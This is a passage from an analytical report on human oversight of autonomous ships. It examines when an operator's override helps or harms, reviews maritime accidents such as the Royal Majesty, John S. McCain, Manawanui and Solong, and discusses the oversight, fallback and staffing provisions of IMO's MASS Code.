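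If the data link fails completely, the ship needs a fallback state that works without help from shore. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, examined remote navigation on inland waterways and considered total loss of the connection a critical risk. It concluded that without a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track, a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse. Keeping an operator aboard removes most of the reason for operating the ship remotely.

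### When a late intervention is worse than none

The argument for a human veto is that a person may have information the software lacks. An operator who sees a wooden boat on camera that the software has not detected can stop the ship from turning into it. The master also remains responsible for the ship and can hardly answer for a manoeuvre that nobody was able to stop. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher, says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that human control is "not just a symbolic emergency button". It requires real authority, awareness of the situation and time.

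An operator who takes control without enough awareness and time can do harm. Suppose the software in the head-on example turns 30 degrees to starboard as soon as the alarm sounds, which would take the ship 0.66 miles clear if nobody intervened. Two and a half minutes after the alarm, an operator notices that the ship is more than 300 metres to the right of its planned route. They assume that the steering has a fault, take control and steer back towards the route, 30 degrees to port of the original course. If the turn takes 90 seconds, the calculated passing distance is about 40 metres, which for large ships means a collision.

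Whether a veto helps on balance depends on how often each kind of mistake happens. Let q be the share of the software's manoeuvres that are wrong, h the chance that the operator stops a wrong one in time, and w the chance that the operator spoils a good one. If both mistakes do equal harm, the veto makes the ship safer only if:

q × h > (1 − q) × w

If 10% of the manoeuvres are wrong and the operator stops 80% of those, the veto is worth having as long as the operator spoils fewer than about 9% of the good ones. If only 1% are wrong, the limit falls to 0.8%, or to 0.3% if the operator is busy and stops only 30% of the wrong manoeuvres. As the software improves, the operator therefore has to spoil a much smaller share of the good manoeuvres for the veto to remain useful. Short warnings make this harder because they reduce the share of wrong manoeuvres the operator stops (h) and probably raise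 the share of good ones the operator spoils (w).

This supports giving the operator more time and better information more than it supports taking the veto away. The calculation treats all wrong manoeuvres as equally serious, but the rare ones that a person catches may be the most serious. The draft of the MASS Code that Christensen and colleagues worked from also required that people be able to override a navigation system at all times, which rules out locking the controls during a turn. A designer can still show the likely result of an override before the operator commits to it. In the example, a short message beside the ship, such as "turning to avoid ship ahead", might have stopped the operator from steering back.

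## What accident investigations show about human oversight

In several serious accidents, the person in charge had far more time than the 386 seconds in the head-on example and still did not act. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had more than 33 hours to notice that they had the wrong position, and the master of the container ship *Solong* had more than half an hour to notice a tanker anchored straight ahead. A takeover begins when someone notices a problem, and nobody on either ship did so in time.

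### A position 17 miles out

On 10 June 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty on Rose and Crown* (1997), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

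| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:00 | The ship leaves Bermuda |
| 12:52 | The satellite (GPS) receiver loses its signal because its antenna cable has come apart |
| 10 June, 18:45 | The chief officer sees a buoy on the radar where he expects one, but it is a different buoy |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report lights that do not fit the planned route |
| About 22:00 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy, although he has not |
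| 22:20 | The ship swerves |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground |

Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed alone. It beeped briefly and showed the letters "DR" on its small display. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and steered by them. The screen showed the ship on its planned track while wind and current were pushing it west.

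The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and would have sounded an alarm if this had differed too much from the GPS position. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed all the way to the shoal. The depth alarm didn't help either, because the crew had left it set to zero.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver. They kept a working Loran-C receiver, which calculated positions from radio transmitters on land, as a backup in case the GPS failed. If the drift was steady, the error grew by about half a mile an hour. An officer who compared the two receivers every hour and investigated any difference of more than two miles would have found the fault by about 5 pm on the first day.

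NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first in its statement of the probable cause. The board also blamed the company's training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It recommended that officers verify the ship's position with more than one source.

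"Overreliance" covers two different mistakes here. The officers who plotted hourly positions were checking the GPS, but only against itself. The second officer had evidence against the GPS, a missing buoy and unexpected lights, and trusted it anyway. An independent position on the same display would have prevented the first mistake without requiring anyone to be more careful. The second officer's mistake was automation bias, and another display might not have changed his mind.

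### Crews who thought their steering had failed

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers trusted equipment that had failed, while the crews of two warships thought that working equipment had broken down.

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. One sailor was handling both the steering and the engines, and the captain ordered the crew to move the engine controls to the next console. The crew mistakenly moved the steering there as well. At about 05:21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

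The steering still worked, but control was at a console that nobody was using. The ship had needed a little starboard rudder to keep straight, so it began to turn to port when the rudder returned to the centre. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, a sailor at first slowed only one of the two propellers, which tightened the turn. At 05:24 the destroyer collided with the tanker. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

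In 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the US Navy, which had led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew had also been using a backup manual mode, which allowed someone at one console to take over the steering without the agreement of the person at the other. The board recommended that the Navy use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. On this ship, manual control had fewer protections against a mistaken transfer, although people tend to think of it as the safe setting.

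According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the board concluded that the bridge crew could still have avoided the collision half a minute before it happened. The ship could probably have moved clear in that time, but the crew were much less likely to have reacted quickly enough. In the earlier head-on example, an operator with nothing else to do needed 60 seconds just to understand the situation, and the destroyer's crew would first have had to discard a wrong explanation.

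The New Zealand survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. All 75 people aboard survived. According to DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss* (2024), the ship was heading towards land on a course of 340 degrees when the crew tried to turn east. It did not respond and left its approved survey area. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* puts the whole sequence at 12 minutes.

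The crew were trying to steer with the controls for the azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push the ship in any direction. The controls had no effect because the autopilot was still on, as gCaptain explains in its account of the final report. The crew thought the controls had failed. The standard procedure for such a failure included checking that the ship was in manual control, but they did not do this.

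In the New Zealand Defence Force's (NZDF's) *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the chief of the Navy said the direct cause of the accident was a series of human errors that left the autopilot engaged. Four months later, NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) listed 12 further factors, including training, that had made the accident more likely. The final account is more useful to other ship operators because "human error" describes the last thing that went wrong and gives them little to change except the people.

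When a ship does not respond to its controls, either something has broken or something else, such as the autopilot, is steering. An officer can check the autopilot in a few seconds, but looking for a thruster fault may take all the time left to act. This is a good reason for every lost-steering procedure to begin by checking what has control. Showing who or what has control right beside the wheel or joystick would be even better.

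The problem also occurs on civilian vessels, not just warships with unusual equipment. In October 2024, a ferry in Québec hit a wharf after the crew failed to transfer engine control from one bridge station to another, according to The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*.

### Watch alarms left off

Large cargo ships must have a bridge navigational watch alarm system, which has a timer that the officer of the watch must reset every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, and 15 seconds later another sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it.

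At the longest setting, up to 12.5 minutes can pass between the officer's last reset and the alarm that calls someone else. A ship at 16 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in that time, compared with 0.9 at the shortest setting. The alarm is quite good protection in open water, but in a fjord the ship may reach the shore before anyone else is called unless the crew chooses a short interval.

The container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, at 05:06 on 22 May 2025. Its second officer admitted that he had fallen asleep, according to Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off prior to*. Norwegian inspectors found that the watch alarm was off before the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The gCaptain forum thread *Ship aground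 in garden near Trondheim, Norway* says that the lookout had gone off watch at 04:20, which would have left the officer alone for the 46 minutes before the grounding.

If the steering equipment was working, it was keeping the ship on a course that the sleeping officer should have changed. The watch alarm is meant to catch this kind of lapse, but whether it would have helped here depends on when he fell asleep. If he fell asleep half an hour before the grounding, a working alarm would have called someone else with at least 17 minutes to spare. If he fell asleep ten minutes before, an alarm on the longest setting might not have sounded in time.

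Although the master had gone off watch five hours before the grounding, prosecutors charged both him and the second officer with breaking Norway's ship safety law. In July 2026 the master decided to admit guilt, and his lawyer said he had overall responsibility for the ship and its crew, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026). The second officer denied being negligent. This account of the *NCL Salten* rests on the inspection, the criminal case and press reports. Norwegian accident investigators do not appear to have published a report on the causes.

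The *Solong* collision is a harder case because the ship's master was probably awake. On 10 March 2025 the *Solong* was sailing from Scotland to Rotterdam when it hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker carrying aviation fuel, off the Humber Estuary in England. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman on the *Solong*, died. The table combines evidence from the master's trial with the timeline in *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2025), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

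| Time (UTC) | Minutes before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 167 | The master takes over the watch, alone |
| About 09:00 | 47 | He probably stops keeping a proper lookout |
| About 09:10 | 37 | The *Solong*'s radar first picks up the tanker |
| 09:17 | 30 | The ships are 8 nautical miles apart |
| 09:35 | 12 | They are about 3 miles apart |
| 09:43 | 4 | They are about a mile apart |
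| 09:47 | 0 | The *Solong* hits the tanker at about 16 knots |

The CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, said the equipment had no faults. The ship kept almost the same course from about 01:30 until it hit the tanker.

The master gave the jury a different story. He said that he had seen the tanker, waited until it was a mile away, and then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering. When the ship did not turn, he said, he looked at the buttons and mistook the robot's head that marked the autopilot for a smiley face. His account would have put the *Solong* in the same group as the *Manawanui*.

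In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge's ruling on the facts, Baker (2026) rejected that account as a lie. The master had sailed with the same stickers for months, and he said nothing to his crew about a steering problem after they abandoned ship. He did almost nothing for a full minute after the impact. The judge thought it more likely that the master had not noticed the tanker until the last moment. A person facing prison has a reason to blame a confusing control panel, so an investigator needs recorded data or other witnesses before accepting such an explanation.

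The official accounts differ on visibility. Prosecutors said the master could have seen the tanker with his own eyes 12 minutes before the collision, when it was about 3 miles away. MAIB's interim report describes visibility as patchy and between 0.25 and 2 miles, which means he could have seen it only between one and seven and a half minutes before the collision. The trial evidence probably deserves more weight because it is later and lawyers on both sides could challenge it. Either way, the radar had been showing the tanker for more than half an hour.

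The master routinely sailed without the watch alarm, and when sentencing him to six years in prison, Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen". But the judge did not find that the alarm would have prevented this collision. That caution is justified, because the chief engineer and the cook had been on the bridge with the master for 20 to 30 minutes of that watch, and an officer who is awake but distracted can press a reset button every few minutes without looking out of the window. The alarm tests whether someone is present and responsive, which requires much less than keeping a lookout.

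MAIB's interim report contains no conclusions about the cause and no recommendations. The full investigation covers watchkeeping, fatigue and the use of the area as an anchorage, but MAIB does not appear to have published a final report yet.

MAIB has reported disabled alarms before. Its *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal of the lookout and the watch alarm among the safety issues in a 2021 grounding off Scotland. In its annual report for 2024, the agency wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them of a problem, according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*.

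Some of that reluctance may be reasonable, because an officer who is already busy has to stop every few minutes to reset a timer that checks they are awake. A timer that resets itself when the officer uses the radar or changes course would be less irritating, and crews might be more willing to leave it on. The ship would still need a second check, such as a collision alarm that calls the master if the officer does not deal with it, in case the officer is awake but looking at the wrong thing.

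### What people ashore could see

The *Solong*'s collision course was also fairly easy for software ashore to detect. The tanker was stationary and the *Solong* was not turning, so the straight-line calculation of the closest point of approach would have given a stable result for at least half an hour.

The evening before, the local VTS centre had advised the tanker where to anchor, but the position was north of the centre's area of responsibility. MAIB's interim report does not describe what the centre's operators could see of the *Solong*, or whether any of them saw it. The *Maria M* investigators, though, expected an operator to react to a ship outside the VTS area.

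Extending the centre's duties to the anchorage would be a sensible response, but operators would have to deal with false warnings. Eight other ships were anchored near the tanker, and passing ships often head towards an anchored vessel for a while before turning, so an alarm set to sound at 8 miles would produce many false warnings. An alarm set at 3 miles would produce fewer and would still have given the operator 12 minutes to call the *Solong*, then the tanker, and then the coastguard. The tanker's crew could at least have moved away from the side the *Solong* was about to hit.

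A radio call might not have reached the *Solong*'s master if he was ignoring everything else on the bridge, but a voice repeating the ship's name is harder to ignore than a symbol on a screen. A call would have been less certain to wake the officer of the *NCL Salten*. For both ships, the most reliable message would have been one that reached a second person on board, which neither AIS nor an ordinary VHF call to the bridge is designed to do.

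A shore centre with access to the *NCL Salten*'s planned route could have detected the missed turn. The Singapore prototypes had planned routes in NYK's trial. The operator would then have needed a quick way to reach the master in his cabin. But sending more data ashore only helps if software or an operator is assigned to check it, as the *Helge Ingstad* collision showed.

### Accidents with uncrewed vessels

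There is much less official evidence about uncrewed vessels. On 19 September 2025, two vessels collided in a wind farm off Felixstowe, in eastern England. One was the *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre boat that carries technicians to wind turbines, and the other was the *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel less than 5 metres long. The *Iceni Legend* took on water but returned to port without help. The *X18* sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

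The weather was clear and the sun was low, according to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the crew transfer* (2026). MAIB has finished its investigation, which covered visibility and communication between the two vessels and the rules for uncrewed vessels, and is drafting the full report. The interim report gives no causes, and it does not describe what the *X18*'s software was doing or whether anyone was watching the vessel remotely, so it is too early to count this accident as a failure of autonomy or human oversight.

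The full report could be valuable whatever the cause, because most discussion of small boats concerns whether an autonomous ship will detect them. In this case the small boat was uncrewed, and a human crew also had to see it. The wreck was lost, and if an uncrewed vessel keeps its only detailed record on board, that record is lost with it. A copy sent ashore over the data link would survive.

Information about the accidents in the US Navy's 2025 drone boat tests off California comes from press accounts. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error. The accidents show that such boats can fail dangerously, but they add little about human oversight because,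 without an official timeline, outsiders can't tell how long the operators had to react or what their screens showed.

### Comparing the five ships

The table leaves out the uncrewed vessels because too little is known about their control at the time.

| Ship | Undetected failure | Unclear control | Disabled safeguard | Time left when someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | GPS signal lost for more than 33 hours | No | Depth alarm set to zero | About 5 minutes |
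| *John S. McCain* | No, the steering worked | Steering moved to another console | Mode allowed a transfer without agreement | About 3 minutes |
| *Manawanui* | No, the thrusters worked | Autopilot still engaged | Crew skipped the control check | Less than 12 minutes |
| *Solong* | No | Master's claim, which the judge rejected | Watch alarm off | Almost none |
| *NCL Salten* | None reported | None reported | Watch alarm off | Probably almost none |

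Only the *Royal Majesty* accident began with an equipment failure. On the two warships, the crews knew something was wrong but looked for the wrong fault. On the *Solong* and the *NCL Salten*, nobody was paying attention, and the safeguard that might have revealed this was off.

Lack of time appears in every row, but it mostly resulted from the other problems. The time budget for the head-on meeting started with an alarm that the operator heard. On these ships, the alarm either did not sound or was too brief for the officers to notice. A company that tests only how quickly its operators respond to an alarm would therefore miss much of what went wrong here. It should also test how long they take to notice a problem when the alarm fails, and whether they can tell a broken control from one that has been transferred to another station.

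### What accident reports leave out

These five cases were selected from well-documented failures, not sampled from voyages in general. They can show that a failure is possible, such as a position error going undetected through a day of hourly checks, but not how common such failures are or whether automation makes ships more dangerous overall.

Watch alarms are a good example. Suppose investigators find that the alarm was off in 30% of groundings. This sounds damning, but if 30% of all ships sail with it off, the alarm makes no measurable difference. Let a be the share of groundings in which the alarm was off, and b the share of all voyages on which it is off. The risk with the alarm off, compared with the risk with it on, is:

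(a / b) ÷ ((1 − a) / (1 − b))

If the alarm was off in 30% of accidents but on only 5% of ordinary voyages, the risk of an accident is about eight times as high with the alarm off as with it on. Accident reports can provide the first figure, but the second has to come from ordinary voyages, for example from the data recorders of ships that arrived safely. Some of the difference in risk might still come from the crews, because a master who switches off an alarm may also be careless in other ways, as the *Solong*'s master seems to have been.

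Accidents that automation prevented are even harder to count, because usually nobody investigates them. Suppose officers without a collision alarm overlook 2% of 1,000 dangerous encounters, which leads to 20 collisions. The owner then installs an alarm that detects 95% of dangerous encounters, and the officers come to rely on it and overlook 4%, or 40. If the alarm's misses are independent of theirs, it misses only 5% of those 40 encounters, so there are two collisions.

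Each of these collisions might lead to a report that an officer relied too much on the alarm. The reports would be correct, even though collisions had fallen by 90%. With these numbers, officers would have to overlook 40% of dangerous encounters before the alarm stopped being useful. The calculation overstates the alarm's benefit if the alarm tends to miss the same things people do, such as a small wooden boat in poor light. But it shows why repeated reports of overreliance aren't enough reason to remove an alarm.

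MAIB's own figures need similar care. Its annual report found no sign that collisions and groundings of merchant ships were becoming less frequent, and described a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers", according to Out-Law News. The agency often sees how watchkeepers fail, but sees much less of the thousands of watches on which an officer saw a ship in time and turned. Its evidence is good support for better alarms but weaker support for replacing the officer, because that would also remove whatever protection officers currently provide against accidents.

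The cause a report gives also depends on what the investigators were asked to find out. MAIB's legal task is to prevent future accidents, and it may not apportion blame except where it has to. The judge in the *Solong* case had to decide how culpable one man was, so he had little reason to examine the anchorage or the owner's arrangements for fatigue. The *Manawanui* inquiry was military. If a researcher put all these accidents in one database under "human error", the total would partly reflect who had investigated them.

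Most of the equipment in these cases was also ordinary automation. The autopilots held a course or followed a track, the watch alarm was a timer, and none of the five ships depended on software that recognised objects or chose manoeuvres under COLREG. The cases therefore provide no evidence about how often an AI system fails to detect a boat or chooses the wrong manoeuvre. Their evidence about people is more likely to apply to autonomous ships, because a supervisor can misunderstand who is in control in much the same way.

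The accidents also support different conclusions about autonomy. The *Stena Immaculate* was 183 metres long, stationary and on the *Solong*'s radar for 37 minutes. A working collision avoidance system with permission to act would very probably have turned the *Solong* in time. More autonomy could have made the *Royal Majesty* accident worse, because software was already steering by the false position, and the lookouts who reported the strange lights were among the few remaining independent sources of information. An uncrewed ship on that route would need a second position source that doesn't share the GPS receiver's inputs, and an instruction to enter its fallback state when the two positions conflict.

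## Human oversight in the IMO code for autonomous ships

The MASS Code would apply to an autonomous cargo ship that lost its satellite position as the *Royal Majesty* did. The ship's navigation system should detect conditions its designers did not plan for and alert the people responsible. If the ship can no longer stay within its limits, it should enter a fallback state. One human master should be responsible for the ship throughout and have the means to step in. IMO invited governments to apply the Code voluntarily from 1 July 2026.

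### From four degrees of autonomy to separate functions

IMO began in 2018 with a regulatory scoping exercise, a review of how its existing rules would apply to ships with few or no people on board. For the review, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

1. Ships with automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board to operate them.
2. Remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board who can take over.
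3. Remotely controlled ships with no seafarers on board.
4. Fully autonomous ships, which make decisions and act by themselves.

In 2019 IMO also issued interim guidelines under which trials should be at least as safe as the existing rules require. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee finished the review in 2021. According to Japan and the Russian Federation's *Introduction of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) operations in IMO instruments* (2022), the committee agreed that any later change to the rules would need a justification. IMO then planned to adopt a voluntary code in mid-2025, but the committee did not adopt it until May 2026, as resolution MSC.595(111).

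The four degrees of autonomy do not appear in the Code, and they would fit few of the ships now in service. For example, a container ship might use software to avoid collisions in open water, have an engineer who works ashore, and rely on its crew to moor it by hand. Its engine room would fit the second degree, its collision avoidance would be close to the fourth, and its mooring would not reach the first. Kei describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore.

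Under paragraph 8.6, the owner instead describes each function separately: who or what performs it, who supervises it and where each of them is. The answers can change during a voyage. The record that accompanies the ship's certificate has space for a table like this invented one:

| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Software on board | Officer on the bridge |
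| Open sea | Engine control | Software on board | Engineer ashore |
| Harbour approach | Collision avoidance | Officer on the bridge | Master on board |
| Harbour approach | Engine control | Software on board | Engineer ashore |

An accident investigator could use the table to see who should have been watching. It is less useful to a VTS operator, who needs to know who currently has control and may not know which phase the ship has reached.

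### What the people in charge should be able to do

Paragraph 8.7 contains the main provisions on oversight. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the software's output, supervise the software, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility.

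The qualification "as appropriate" is necessary. The collision avoidance program that Patil and colleagues simulated recalculates ten times a second, and nobody could verify every result. A person can check the larger choices, such as whether to turn behind a ferry or slow down for it, but the owner and the flag State have to decide which choices those are.

Under paragraph 10.7, the software should also give operators timely information and, where necessary, confirm what their actions have done. A clear message that the autopilot was still steering might have helped the crew of the *Manawanui*. (The Code does not cover naval ships.)

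Under paragraph 16.5, the controls for overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give a person control immediately. They need to be independent because an override button built into the navigation program would stop working if the program froze.

"Immediately" describes the equipment, and "ample time" describes what the remote operator needs, because even with a perfect override the operator still has to notice the alarm and understand the traffic. An instant override also makes it easier for a confused operator to spoil a good manoeuvre, so an owner who provides one without giving the operator ample time may make the ship more dangerous.

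Paragraph 18.2.5 covers the transfer of control between a ship and a remote centre, or between centres. People in two places should not be able to control the ship at once, both the ship and the centre should show where control is, and the transfer should not cause a loss of control. These provisions address much of what went wrong on the *John S. McCain*, but the paragraph, like the destroyer's backup mode, does not require the person giving up control to agree to the transfer.

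Remote centres may also change masters much more often than ships do. On a conventional ship, one master normally stays in command for a whole voyage. If masters ashore work eight-hour shifts, a ten-day voyage involves 29 changes of command.

Chapter 13 deals with alerts. Where practicable, there should be only one alert for each situation, because one failed data link could otherwise set off separate alarms for the cameras, the radar and the engine monitor. The alert should be handled only at the desk of the operator in charge of the task, although other desks can display it and the master should receive alerts at all times. The most useful provision calls for an alert when a critical system is about to exceed its design limits, which gives the operator more time to respond than on the *Royal Majesty*, where the receiver beeped only after it had lost the signal.

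If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. Chapter 13 has no equivalent rule for other alerts, though it builds on IMO's existing standard for alerts on the bridge.

Under paragraph 9.10, the ship's systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and the software's decisions. Investigators should be able to get this data on request. Such a log could have shown whether the *Solong*'s master really tried to switch to manual steering.

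Keeping logs for thirty days is usually enough after an accident, because people notice accidents at once. Thirty days is short for near misses and for the ordinary voyages that researchers need as a comparison, so much of that evidence will be lost if owners delete their logs after a month.

### When a ship loses its data link

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is sailing along a coast at 12 knots while a remote operator supervises it. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which defines where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and with what data coverage. Each system also has its own limits, which IMO calls its operational design domain. The ship has both a satellite link and a mobile link because a single failure should not reduce its connection to the operator's centre.

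| What happens | State under the Code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both links work | Normal operation | The ship follows its plan |
| The satellite link fails, but the mobile link can carry all the data | Degraded state | The ship continues within its envelope, and the operator gets an alert about the lost backup |
| The mobile link fails too | Fallback state | The ship follows a predefined response, such as slowing down and going to a waiting area |
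| The engine then fails and the ship drifts towards rocks | Beyond the fallback state | The company activates a contingency plan, such as anchoring the ship and calling tugs |

A degraded state is therefore a problem in one system that the ship as a whole can still handle. When a lost link returns, the ship should leave the fallback state by a procedure the owner also defined in advance.

The owner has some choice about where the degraded state ends and the fallback state begins. If the envelope requires an unbroken link, a ten-second dropout puts the ship into its fallback state, and a ship that slows down needlessly several times a day is a hazard to others. But a ship allowed to continue for five minutes without a link covers a nautical mile with nobody able to intervene. The Code does not specify how long a ship may continue without a link. During the committee's discussion, which IMO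 published in July 2026, delegations raised concerns that the Code did not sufficiently cover connectivity. The record includes a proposal for an analysis of network capacity and for oversight similar to that of the maritime distress radio system.

Two of the safeguards fail when both links are down. The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the message cannot reach them, so the centre has to treat silence as a warning. The override controls ashore also stop working because they depend on a link to the ship, so with nobody on board, no human can intervene until a link returns.

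The fallback state is probably meant to take the human's place during that time. IMO wants owners to define fallback states in advance, assess their risks and be able to test them. The ship should have more than one available if the risk assessment shows a need for it.

But a ship on its way to a waiting area is still navigating. It has to avoid the ferry and the wooden boat with the same sensors as before, and no operator can correct it. Owners should therefore test the fallback state at least as thoroughly as normal operation.

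The company should also be able to cut the ship's link to the remote centre if an attacker gets into the centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless people at another secure location can take over.

### Can one operator always be ready for several ships?

Under paragraph 8.7.2, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. Taken literally, this rules out having one operator oversee several ships, because an operator steering one ship past a ferry isn't prepared to take over another.

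IMO is unlikely to have meant that, because other provisions of the Code cover centres that operate several ships, and desks that display alerts from more than one ship and can transfer them to another desk. Paragraph 8.7.2 makes more sense as a duty of the whole centre, which should always have somebody free for each ship.

The table shows how close a centre with six ships could come to this. As in the earlier example, each ship sends ten requests for help a day and needs attention 5% of the time.

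| Staffing for six ships | Requests that find nobody free | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, each with their own three ships | 9.8% | About six times a day |
| Two operators who share all six | 2.3% | About once every 18 hours |
| Three operators who share all six | 0.1% | About once every two weeks |

Sharing the ships among operators helps a great deal without extra staff, but an operator who may have to take over any of six ships will know less about each one, and so may need longer to understand its situation. The figures again assume that each ship needs help independently of the others, and no normal level of staffing would be enough if fog made all six need an operator at once. Under the Code, an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should at least count as an alarm.

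No centre can "always" answer every request, so a flag State has to decide how many requests may go unanswered and what each ship does in the meantime.

### What "ample time" means without a number

There is a good reason to leave out a number. A harbour ferry and a 325,000-tonne ore carrier need very different amounts of warning. The Code is also largely goal-based, which means that it sets the result and lets the owner show how to achieve it. But a flag State can't check whether time is ample without comparing two numbers:

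- **Time available:** from the alert to the last moment at which an order would still work
- **Time needed:** for the operator to notice, understand and decide, plus the delay in the data link

In the head-on meeting with a 60-degree turn, 167 seconds were available. A free operator needed 95 seconds, but one who was busy with another ship needed 245. An approval test that used only a free operator would not reveal this shortfall.

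People also differ in how much time they need. Three minutes would be enough for the average master in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, but at least nine of the 47 would arrive late.

A better test would time a group of operators in a simulator, including when a second ship has a problem, and require the time available to exceed what 95% of them need. Flag States could base such a test on two provisions of the Code, although neither mentions response times. Under the first, remote operators should take part in validating the system in real-case scenarios before certification. Under the second, the owner's summary of who does what should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

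Although a published number could lead some owners to design only to the minimum, without one each flag State can accept a different standard, and an owner can choose the flag. Even if IMO sets no common figure, flag States could reduce this problem by publishing the times they accept for each type of ship.

### How many ships can one master answer for?

The Code limits each ship to one responsible master at a time, but IMO sets no limit on how many ships one master can be responsible for and relies on approval instead. Each ship needs its own safe manning document, which states the minimum crew and remote staff. A centre that operates several ships also needs a plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, and every flag State that issued one of the ships' manning documents must approve the plan. If the ships sail under four flags, the strictest flag State may in practice set the limit for all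 of the centre's ships.

When a company adds a second ship to a centre that a flag State approved for one, the flag State may need to review the original assumptions. This provision is useful, but the word "may" leaves the decision open. A review should be routine, because each added ship makes it harder to meet both paragraph 8.7.2 and the requirement for ample time.

The Code also indirectly limits how many crewed ships one master can command, because the master must be on board if anyone else is. The three ships that a single technician supervised in the Norwegian trial all had crews, so they would need three masters if the Code applied to them, even if their engineers moved ashore.

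That rule covers "crew or persons on board", which includes a pilot who boards an uncrewed ship or a technician who comes to repair a radar. Under chapter 21, a ship should also be able to accommodate people it has rescued and let them communicate with the remote centre. On a literal reading of the rule, the master should then join them, which is impossible in mid-ocean. A flag State can reasonably treat rescues as an exception. How the rule applies to pilots needs to be clearer, because many ports require them and an uncrewed ship may have to take one on every visit.

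Emergencies are another reason for caution, because the master and dedicated operators should be able to take control when an emergency alarm goes off and keep it until the emergency is over. If the master is also responsible for two other ships, someone else has to take command of those, and should have enough time to become familiar with each ship first. The centre therefore needs a spare master as well as spare operators.

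On a conventional ship, the master can hand the watch to officers and sleep. It is less clear what a master ashore may hand over, and to whom. The committee decided that, at this stage, the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

### Certificates and approval

A ship under the Code needs a MASS Safety Certificate, and a remote centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The flag State issues these certificates or authorises another organisation, usually a classification society, to do so. The owner submits a preliminary design for approval, tests the ship and its systems, and applies for final approval. Simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests.

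A ship may start work before its tests are finished, under a provisional certificate that the flag State limits to a certain period and area. During its discussion, the committee was uncertain whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue these certificates. The adopted text makes the flag State responsible, but one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters. The owner of a ship still being tested may therefore need the consent of both the flag State and the coastal State.

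Under the Code, surveyors should also examine an approved ship again after major changes to its autonomous systems, such as updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of the software. A retrained camera system could be compatible, secure and stable but still miss more wooden boats than the old one. Flag States should therefore treat any change in what the software detects or decides as major and have the owner repeat the relevant tests.

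Two months before the Code's adoption, IACS (2026), the association of the main classification societies, called the lack of clear requirements the primary obstacle to autonomous ships. It supported a voluntary code and a period of learning from its use, and was preparing its own recommendations on risk assessment and data links. Some delegations worried instead that detailed rules would block technology still in development. Both concerns are reasonable. Classification societies can supply much of the missing technical detail, but they are less likely to settle how many ships one person may supervise, because that number also affects owners' costs and seafarers' jobs.

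### What the committee left for later

The chapter on the human element was one of the last parts of the Code to be finished. In March 2025, Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), drafted with the shipmasters' federation, sought changes to it. A working group spent much of a week on the chapter that autumn. The committee still left several questions for the experience-building phase, in which States apply the voluntary Code and report what they learn.

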